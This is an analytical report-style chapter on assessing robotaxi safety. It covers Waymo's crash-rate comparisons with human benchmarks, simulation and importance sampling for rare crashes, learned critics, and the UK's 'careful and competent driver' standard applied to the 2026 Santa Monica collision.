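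Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles an assessor should drive a new version after the old one has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more driving is needed. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a car that moves to a new city.

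Waymo evaluates each release beforehand under its own safety framework. It uses the later crash record to check that process, not to approve releases, which is a more defensible use of the data. A long series of releases with few crashes is evidence that the process works, but it doesn't show whether the process would catch a particular fault in the next release.

### Different roads and weather

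Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where the company says its mileage is still too limited. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is therefore not direct evidence about freeways, from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026. The cities in the data also get little snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

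Even within a city, robotaxis and human drivers use the roads differently. Waymo gives more weight in its benchmark to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark may be too lenient or too strict, depending on when the cars drive. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the benchmark is too strict.

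### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by counting vehicles involved in crashes per mile, rather than crashes per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own car and that car's miles, so the right human figure to compare it with is one in 100. If the company used one in 200 instead, a robotaxi that crashed as often as a person would appear twice as dangerous.

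The other choices are more open to dispute. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable baseline. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrived at 1.27. Part of the difference comes from an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. This adjustment accounts for nearly all the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to 1.87.

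The rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo used the counties where it operates and gave more weight to the streets its cars use most. Dense streets have more crashes, so some adjustment is reasonable. But if we use the institute's rates for the four cities it studied, correct them for under-reporting, and keep Waymo's benchmark for Atlanta, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 600, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 70%. The benefit is still large, but its size depends on choices that reasonable researchers make differently.

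The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but add that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo says it is measuring the effect on the status quo, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive people can't be calculated in the same way because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars. This rules out the age of other people's cars as the main explanation for the difference, but does not rule out drunk driving.

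### Which crashes get counted

People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while companies risk penalties if they omit one (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for this underreporting only when comparing all injury crashes, so its advantage in airbag and serious crashes may be larger than it appears.

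Empty cars have the opposite effect. A human-driven car always has someone inside, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars whose crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Someone was injured, or the outcome was unknown, in 19% of the crashes with an empty car and 45% of those with an occupied one. Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that caused an injury.

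Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for each mile of human driving they replaced.

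Companies also write their own crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang concluded that the model's classifications reflected the companies' account of events, and used the contact records instead. Waymo's main comparisons avoid most of this problem because they rely on injuries and airbag deployments, which are harder to obscure with wording.

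Waymo counts only crashes in which its car made contact with something, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. So if a stopped robotaxi forces two other drivers to swerve into each other, the comparison leaves out that crash.

### A low average can hide a dangerous habit

Yoshida and Koopman accept that low crash rates matter, but in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* they contrast these rates with reports of robotaxis running red lights, driving into floods and passing stopped school buses. Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so much lower than that of human drivers if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations people face. That is true of common situations, but handling a rare one badly has little effect on the average.

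Suppose a fault causes one extra injury crash at a school bus every 100 million miles. Over Waymo's whole record, the fault would add about three crashes to 183, far too few to notice, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 82%. But if human drivers injured someone at a school bus once every billion miles, the robotaxis would be more than ten times as dangerous to children at school buses.

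Many such habits also cause no crash for a long time. This is weak evidence of safety, as the zero-event formula shows when we count occasions instead of miles. A fleet that has passed a stopped school bus 50 times without hitting anyone has shown only that the chance of hitting someone is probably below 3/50, or 6%, each time. A risk near that limit would be unacceptable, and safety engineers would not wait for a collision before fixing the fault.

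Average rates can hide more ordinary weaknesses too. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched situations but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. The data combined driverless cars with cars that had driver assistance, so the figure may not apply to Waymo, but it shows why an assessor should examine separate conditions as well as the total. Each condition has fewer crashes, however, which makes its estimated rate less certain. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for human drivers, but based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to almost four times as high.

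### Crashes that someone else caused

Some supporters of robotaxis want to count only the crashes that the robotaxi caused. They argue that a company shouldn't lose public trust because a drunk driver ran into its car, and that the car's sensors usually record enough to establish what happened. Counting this way would also match the claim in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is about causing crashes rather than being in them.

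Koopman objects that a car can be dangerous without being to blame. If a robotaxi often braked for no reason, human drivers might run into it twice as often as into other cars. The law could blame the drivers behind every time, but twice as many people would be hurt. Koopman also describes a robotaxi that turned in front of a speeding oncoming car. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault, but a careful driver would not have made the turn. Courts can take years to assign blame, and a settlement may leave the question open. In the meantime, the company decides whether its own car was at fault.

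Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so this objection doesn't affect its headline figures. The data also provide a partial test of the braking example. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, although the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. This is some evidence that Waymo has not simply traded crashes it would cause for crashes that others cause.

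A count of at-fault crashes is useful if independent people assign the blame and the human benchmark uses the same rule. Comparing a robotaxi's at-fault crashes with all human crashes would be misleading, because the average driver is also blameless in many crashes. Koopman would publish both at-fault and total crashes, because if only at-fault crashes fall, the blame may have moved to other drivers while just as many people are hurt. The European test of unreasonable risk depends on the total number of crashes.

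## Arguing from simulated driving

A new software release has no road miles, and crash statistics can reveal a dangerous fault only after it has hurt people. Simulation lets engineers test the release before it goes on the road. They can have a simulated child step out from behind a parked van at a thousand different moments and compare how the old and new software respond. Waymo has examined tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with a few hundred million driverless miles on the road. Simulated miles are better evidence of safety when the simulation closely matches a real street, including how traffic reacts to the car.

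### Replayed traffic and closed-loop simulation

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and plans a path, and a program compares the plan with what the human driver did. The car never carries out the plan. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next image still comes from the human driver's position, so the error can't grow as it would on the road. Guan and colleagues conclude that a close match with recorded paths is only limited evidence of safe driving.

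In closed-loop simulation, the car carries out its plan, the simulated sensors show the scene from its new position, and other road users react to it. Some simulators leave out these reactions. In the *Lao Siji* (2026) experiments, AlpaSim draws the scene from wherever the policy takes the car, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This can produce false crashes, because a recorded car behind won't slow down if the policy brakes sooner than the human driver did. It can also hide danger, because a driver who waited at a junction in the recording will wait in every test, however recklessly the policy turns.

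In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests at intersections in nuPlan, a public driving benchmark. They measured how often the car came within a second of a collision, and found a correlation of only about 0.43 between the two sets of results. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar gap for end-to-end policies, and planning more often did not reliably close it.

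### Estimating a rare event

Suppose a crash happens in one of every million simulated runs. If $p$ is this probability and $n$ the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

An error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the crash happens only when a neighbouring driver cuts in sharply. In ordinary traffic someone does so in one run in 10,000, and the car then crashes one time in 100, so it crashes in one run in a million. If an engineer makes the driver cut in on every run, 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Because the cut-in is 10,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is again one in a million,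 with the same 10% error.

In general, let $P(x)$ be the probability that ordinary traffic behaves in a particular way $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered traffic does. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

### When the reweighting fails

The method misses any crash that the altered traffic never produces. Suppose the car also hits a stationary lorry in one of every 100,000 runs in which nobody cuts in. The true rate is then about 11 per million, but the test's estimate is still one per million, because every test run contains a cut-in.

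Keeping a few ordinary runs makes the formula correct on average but hardly helps the engineer. If 100 of the 10,000 runs have ordinary traffic, the chance that any of them includes the lorry crash is about one in 1,000. So 999 out of 1,000 such tests would still give an estimate of about one per million. In the remaining test, the lorry crash would get a weight of about 100 and raise the estimate to 10,000 per million.

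Weights also become unstable in long or crowded simulations, because a run's weight is a product with one factor for each altered action. Doubling the probability of 20 actions changes the weight by a factor of about a million, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate.

Reweighting also can't correct errors in the simulator's model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate, no matter how many runs the engineer adds.

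### Training traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) kept the weights manageable by altering very few actions. The simulated vehicles follow a model of recorded human driving except at critical moments. The program then picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that that vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre.

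The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the estimated crash rate more precise rather than for causing as many crashes as possible. Most moments in traffic are no use for learning about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data, which left less than 1% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues estimated the crash rate to within 30% using about 91,000 runs of 400 metres in trained traffic. Ordinary traffic took 190 million runs, about 2,100 times as many, and gave a matching crash rate. The trained traffic also sped up the testing of a second driving system about a thousandfold without further training. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other,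 compared with more than 20 million on each in ordinary traffic.

In one variant of the training, the network learned only from traffic it was generating itself, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The successful version is "unbiased", meaning that its average result equals that of the simulated ordinary traffic. It covers vehicles and road layouts but not, for example, weather.

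Several of the same researchers extended the method to a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware through about 3,500 laps and estimated one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found unexpected faults, including one that left the car stuck in a roundabout whenever another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed that bug. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by missed detections. Engineers can't test an end-to-end policy this way because it needs simulated sensor data.

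Other methods search for failures without estimating how often they happen. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) varied situations taken from real crashes in China and covered 84% of those that were dangerous for Baidu's Apollo software. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) mixes real and virtual vehicles and adjusts how aggressively they drive based on the tested car's responses. Such a search may find 50 faults quickly, but it doesn't show whether a fleet would meet them every day or never. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) recommends choosing tests by both likelihood and potential harm, so that rare but deadly situations get enough attention.

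### Waymo's simulator and Critic

Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. This simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from videos to generate interactive scenes, and it produces both camera images and laser data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users, or describe the weather in words. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, but this one generates what the car would have seen. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

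According to Waymo, a separate model called the Critic checks driving in simulation and in recordings from the road for unsafe or illegal behaviour and uncomfortable braking. Waymo uses the simulator and the Critic to train the driving policy by reinforcement learning. When the Critic flags bad driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, retrains the policy, tests it in simulation, and uses the Critic to check the fix.

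Any safety argument from simulation requires that the scenarios cover what matters, that simulated people and sensors behave like real ones, and that the scoring identifies unsafe driving. Two months after Waymo published the simulated flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into deep water in San Antonio. A simulator that can generate floods prevents this only if engineers test the right floods, the simulated water looks like real water to the car, and the scoring treats driving into it as a failure.

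Generated scenes make it easier to cover rare hazards, but a person or program still has to identify which hazards to generate. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars encounter when driving autonomously.

### Comparing simulators with the road

The simulated human drivers in the Autoware study crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 times for real drivers in Michigan. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu, Wang and colleagues adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). A better test would be whether the adjusted simulation also predicts crashes in a town whose data were not used for the adjustment.

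Luo and colleagues, at NVIDIA, compared real drives with simulations of the same drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre, the correlation was above 0.9. They used these pairs to correct a larger set of simulated drives:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Here $F_i$ is a real measurement, $G_i$ its simulated counterpart, and $G'_j$ a measurement from one of the $k$ additional simulated drives. The number $\beta$ reflects how well the simulation predicts reality. If the simulator makes every gap a metre too large, the error cancels. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations, the estimate of the average closest distance at intersections was as precise as one from 807 real drives.

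But the method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these may not capture rare dangers. Their simulator also reconstructed real drives, which is easier than simulating an invented event such as a tornado. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, so the simulated runs helped very little.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, tested two versions of an end-to-end policy on a real road in an electric van. Reinforcement learning had raised the policy's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 0.861 to 0.904. In all six pairs of drives on a route with a left-hand bend, the improved version got further before the safety driver stepped in, by an average of 10 metres. Neither version got round the bend on any drive, even though the speed limit was only 14 km/h. The simulator had ranked the versions correctly, but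 a safety argument must also show that the better one is good enough. The researchers had not trained either version on data from the van, which may explain much of the failure.

A simulator can also reproduce a car's path correctly but get the forces on it wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a simulated car that turned like the real one but had between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's peak sideways acceleration and about a tenth of its roll. The researchers noticed the error only when they compared the simulated car with the real one.

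Such comparisons are rare. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that nobody can exactly repeat the traffic at a real junction for a second policy, and that staging it could endanger other road users.

### Telling a simulator what counts as a failure

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can detect every simulated collision. But as Koopman and colleagues point out, bad driving doesn't always lead to a collision, and a collision is sometimes the safest choice. They propose a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code" to help decide whether a car has passed a test. It would cover exceptions, such as when a car may cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, and courtesies, such as letting others merge. Writing it would raise the same problems as translating traffic law into logic.

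In 150 simulated runs at a pedestrian crossing, Autoware hit nobody, so it passed. But in six of them, it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the person had left it. Liu and colleagues classed this as aggressive, using a threshold they had to choose. They couldn't simply reward larger margins, because too much caution can also cause crashes.

Simulation can make some definitions unnecessary. Suppose a ball rolls into the road in 1,000 runs, and in 50 of them a child follows. A policy that drives past at 40 km/h will hit some of these children, so its carelessness shows up in the crash rate without anyone having to define carelessness. But somebody has to make simulated children run after balls and decide how often, so the knowledge missing from the written constraint has to be in the model of how people behave.

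Crash rates don't capture mistakes that cause no collision. On an otherwise empty simulated freeway, a car that slips past the patrol cars running a traffic break completes its journey safely. To count this as a failure, the simulator needs either a written rule about traffic breaks or a judge that has learned to recognise them, perhaps from human ratings. Scoring the test therefore still depends on the requirement that nobody could state.

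### One model for driver, simulator and judge

Waymo adapts a single foundation model, a large network trained for many uses, as driver, simulator and Critic. It then trains smaller versions of each to run fast enough. Waymo argues that all three benefit from the same knowledge of the world. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which make simulation more efficient and give the Critic specific items to check. Waymo argues that a discerning Critic keeps the driver from evaluating its own performance.

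The driver, simulator and Critic could also share blind spots because they come from the same foundation model. If that model misclassified a traffic break as ordinary slow traffic, the driver might overtake, the simulator might show the other vehicles continuing as normal, and the Critic might approve. Suppose the driver makes a serious error in one scene in 1,000 and the Critic misses 5% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, the Critic misses an error in one scene in 20,000. If their common training makes the Critic miss half of the driver's serious errors, it misses one in every 2,000 scenes.

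In a small study of a related problem, Huang and colleagues used a learned critic to choose the examples for retraining a driving policy and then to decide whether to keep the result. They trained on scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and held out scenes from Boston as an independent test. The critic approved three retrained policies, all of which scored worse on the Boston scenes than the policies they replaced.

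The judge needs both accurate scoring and test scenes that the training process can't influence. In another set of runs, exact benchmark scores on the training loop's own scenes would have led to the approval of 8 of 15 updates that made driving in Boston worse. Using hidden scenes and a strict statistical test, the researchers accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 changes for the worse.

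Waymo has far more data than this experiment, and it also learns of failures through collisions, police citations and complaints, which don't depend on its own models. An assessor could measure the blind spot directly by checking how many of these failures the Critic had already flagged.

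## Comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver

Crash rates leave out bad driving that hurts nobody, and a simulator can detect such driving only if someone has defined it. Courts judge human drivers without a complete definition of bad driving. To decide whether someone drove negligently past a school, for example, they consider what a careful driver would have done there. Several governments and researchers want to judge self-driving cars the same way.

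The resulting safety argument has three premises. The first is that a car is acceptably safe if it drives at least as well as a careful and competent human in the situations it will meet. The second is that an assessor can work out what such a human would have done in each situation. The third is that the car did at least as well in a fair sample of situations. "Careful" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable", so someone still has to use judgement, but they can judge one case at a time instead of writing a rule for all cases in advance.

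### The standard in law

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a human driver. The transport secretary has to publish a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether it can. The statement must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall.

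The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, includes a draft statement that sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some people had told the department this was too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that adding requirements to the international ones could delay the safety benefits. It also considers careful and competent drivers safer than average ones.

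The draft's ten principles describe behaviour instead of setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions. The department explains that small early fleets would not produce enough data to test such a target, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Under Principle 3, a vehicle should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". Under Principle 10, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in comparable places. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the full authorisation system in the second half of 2027.

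Driving examiners already judge this kind of behaviour, and Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

UN Regulation 157 uses a simple model of a driver to set the performance required of automated lane-keeping systems on motorways. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes it as a fixed response time model, in which the driver notices a danger, waits a set time and then brakes. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, but people's response times vary with the situation. In one simulator experiment, drivers took about four seconds to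 respond to an oncoming car that had begun to steer towards their lane. Drivers respond much faster when a car close in front brakes hard.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman propose that a "computer driver" should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and that the manufacturer should be responsible for any breach. Koopman (2024) outlines the test in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*. It considers whether a breach of this duty caused the harm and whether a human who drove that way would have been negligent. Because the test concerns how the car drove, an injured person would not have to find the fault in a neural network.

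Koopman applies the test to two moments in the 2023 Cruise crash. First, the robotaxi accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk when, in Koopman's view, it was easy to predict that another car would hit her. Later, it moved while she was underneath it, which it should not have done. The first moment is harder to judge because it depends on what a driver should have expected.

### Modelling an attentive driver

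Engineers need a computer model of the human driver to use the standard in thousands of simulations. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. Scanlon and colleagues say that no such perfectly consistent driver exists. Waymo (2022) describes using the model to evaluate new software releases and to help decide when to remove the human driver from its cars.

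The first difficulty is deciding when to start timing the driver's response. In a laboratory, timing starts when a light comes on and ends when the person presses a pedal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that traffic often has no such clear starting moment. For example, a car waiting at a side road may creep forward, pause and then pull out.

NIEON treats the response as a change of belief. At first the driver expects the other car to wait. Annotators mark when the first surprising evidence against this appears, $T_1$, and when that evidence is complete, $T_2$. The ramp-up time is $T_2 - T_1$. Waymo fitted a statistical model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, and the model uses the ramp-up time to predict how long an attentive driver takes to respond. The ramp-up is shorter and the response faster when the other car shoots out of the side road than when it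 creeps out.

The model then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve left or right while braking, within limits based on how sharply people steer in near-crashes. The simulation tries all three responses and excludes any swerve that would leave the road or hit something fixed, such as a raised kerb.

NIEON covers only the emergency. Until then, the simulated human drives at exactly the same speed and in the same position as the Waymo did. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to separate how well a driver reacts to a conflict from how well the driver avoids getting into one.

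### Sixteen reconstructed conflicts

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and similar records, without knowing that the work was for Waymo. After excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads, the researchers had 72 crashes left. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the original drivers. When both drivers were in suitable vehicles, the researchers tested the software in each driver's place separately.

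In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash by doing something surprising, such as failing to yield. It avoided all 52 crashes by not repeating the action. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of these crashes without an emergency manoeuvre. In three others, another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required emergency braking or steering, and the researchers ran NIEON on those.

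| In the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence by itself, but in all six cases where NIEON crashed, Waymo's software either avoided the collision or made a serious injury less likely, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. All six involved a vehicle turning left across the other's path. In the few pedestrian and cyclist emergencies, both NIEON and Waymo's software avoided every collision, so the study provides little evidence about how the two would compare when a child runs into the road.

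Waymo built both the software and NIEON, the model it was compared with, and the software dates from 2022. The study is still reasonable evidence that Waymo's system could react at least as well as an attentive person in these conflicts. The software avoided 12 crashes by reacting to an emergency and 20 by driving in a way that prevented one, and a comparison with NIEON can't measure that preventive driving.

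In one case, this made NIEON hit a turning car slightly harder than the driver in the original crash had. That driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON drove at the limit because Waymo's software did.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

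Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the difference matters, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph. Waymo presented the result as demonstrating its system's safety benefit.

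In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman replied that a careful driver would have been more cautious before the girl came into view. It was drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby, and it was foreseeable that a child might step out between cars. Koopman thought Waymo's reasoning followed the NIEON approach, which considers only what happens once the danger is visible.

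Suppose the girl appears at a distance $D$ from the point of impact. A driver approaching at speed $v$, who responds after $r$ seconds and then needs a distance $s(v)$ to stop, avoids hitting her if

$$vr + s(v) \le D$$

NIEON provides the human's $r$ and $s$ but takes $v$ from the car under test. Waymo's comparison therefore covers how quickly the car reacted but not its speed, which is the subject of Koopman's objection.

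By a rough calculation, the Waymo's whole advantage could come from responding a quarter of a second sooner, if both drivers brake as hard as NIEON did in the 2022 study. The human must start braking about 2.1 metres before the point of impact to slow from 17 mph to 14, and the Waymo must start about 4.1 metres before it to slow from 17 mph to 6. At 17 mph, a car covers the two-metre difference in a quarter of a second.

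Suppose the human had approached more slowly and the girl had appeared at the same distance. If this driver takes one second to respond, approaching at 15 mph reduces the impact speed from 14 mph to about 7. Slowing by 2 mph in advance lowers the impact speed nearly as much as the Waymo's faster reaction does. At 10 mph the driver needs 1.8 metres to stop and has at least 2.1, so there is no collision, even if the response takes longer than a second.

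The two sides can therefore agree on every measurement and still judge the car differently, depending on when they start the comparison. The Waymo probably did better than an attentive human would have after the girl appeared. But if the comparison starts when the car turns into a street full of families, the result depends on how fast a careful driver would have gone. Koopman suggests it could start even earlier, since Waymo was already under scrutiny for passing school buses and arguably should have kept its cars away from schools at such times.

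In Waymo's favour, its car was well below the speed limit, and the police said that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). But a careful driver allows for children who cross in the wrong place. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the car was doing 17 mph. The car might have slowed because of the children, or still have been accelerating after the turn.

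NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before the collision, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Investigators could measure how fast people usually drive past the morning drop-off queue, but they would still have to decide which of those people were driving carefully.

### Can a model anticipate?

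In June 2026 Waymo introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo (2026) says that ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, as well as how the driver reacts. If ReD can do this reliably, it could address much of Koopman's objection.

The research behind it appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts how the scene could develop and compares these predictions with the outcomes it is set to prefer, such as making progress, staying in its lane and not crashing. Its initial predictions assume that other drivers will probably follow the rules. When its current plan starts to look bad, "surprise" builds up, and once this passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

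In one simulated run, the driver follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The total response time of 1.4 seconds comes from the situation and the model's settings, so nobody has to mark the start and end of the surprising evidence by hand.

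Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third kind, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Its typical response times differed from those of people in a driving simulator by about 0.2 seconds or less. This is good evidence that the model can predict human reactions in a new situation.

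The study is much weaker evidence about how drivers anticipate hazards near a school. Each of its three conflicts involved one other car, which was already visible, and no pedestrians. The researchers report that the part of the model that seeks information affects its behaviour when the view is limited, which might make it slow down beside parked cars. To judge the car in Santa Monica against the model, they would have to show that the model slows as careful people do when children may be hidden.

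A model that accurately imitates human drivers can also set too low a standard for a robotaxi. In one version of the oncoming-car test, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. The more limited version describes people better, but a robotaxi could match it while crashing in four out of five such encounters, even though a machine might be able to avoid many of those crashes.

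### A human standard for a machine

The legal standard works fairly well for mistakes that people rarely make. No careful driver would follow a road into deep water or drag someone along the street, so an assessor can conclude that the car drove badly without understanding how the network failed. The computer models cover far fewer of these mistakes. NIEON models a driver's response to another road user's surprising behaviour. There may be no such behaviour when a car drives into a flood or past a stopped school bus, so a car could outperform the model in every emergency and still fail the legal standard.

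Comparing one car with one person can also miss harm caused by a whole fleet running the same software. A driver who hesitates at a dead traffic light causes a short delay, but in the San Francisco power failure many Waymos stopped at once. The UK draft therefore supplements the human comparison with requirements specific to machines. Under Principle 9, for example, a vehicle should recognise the limits of its design and have a strategy for when it may exceed them.

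A fair comparison would also let the car use strengths that people lack. For example, a car that reacts a quarter of a second sooner than a person can drive slightly faster with the same risk to a child. But the comparison has to cover the whole approach, including the choice of speed. If the human model is always given the car's speed, a company could make its cars drive faster and the test wouldn't show the added danger, because the model would speed up too.

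### Single crashes and average risk

Waymo's low average crash rate doesn't show whether its car was careful in Santa Monica. Koopman considers statistics irrelevant to negligence, because good drivers "don't get free passes to run red lights". A person with thirty years of safe driving can still be liable for one careless act.

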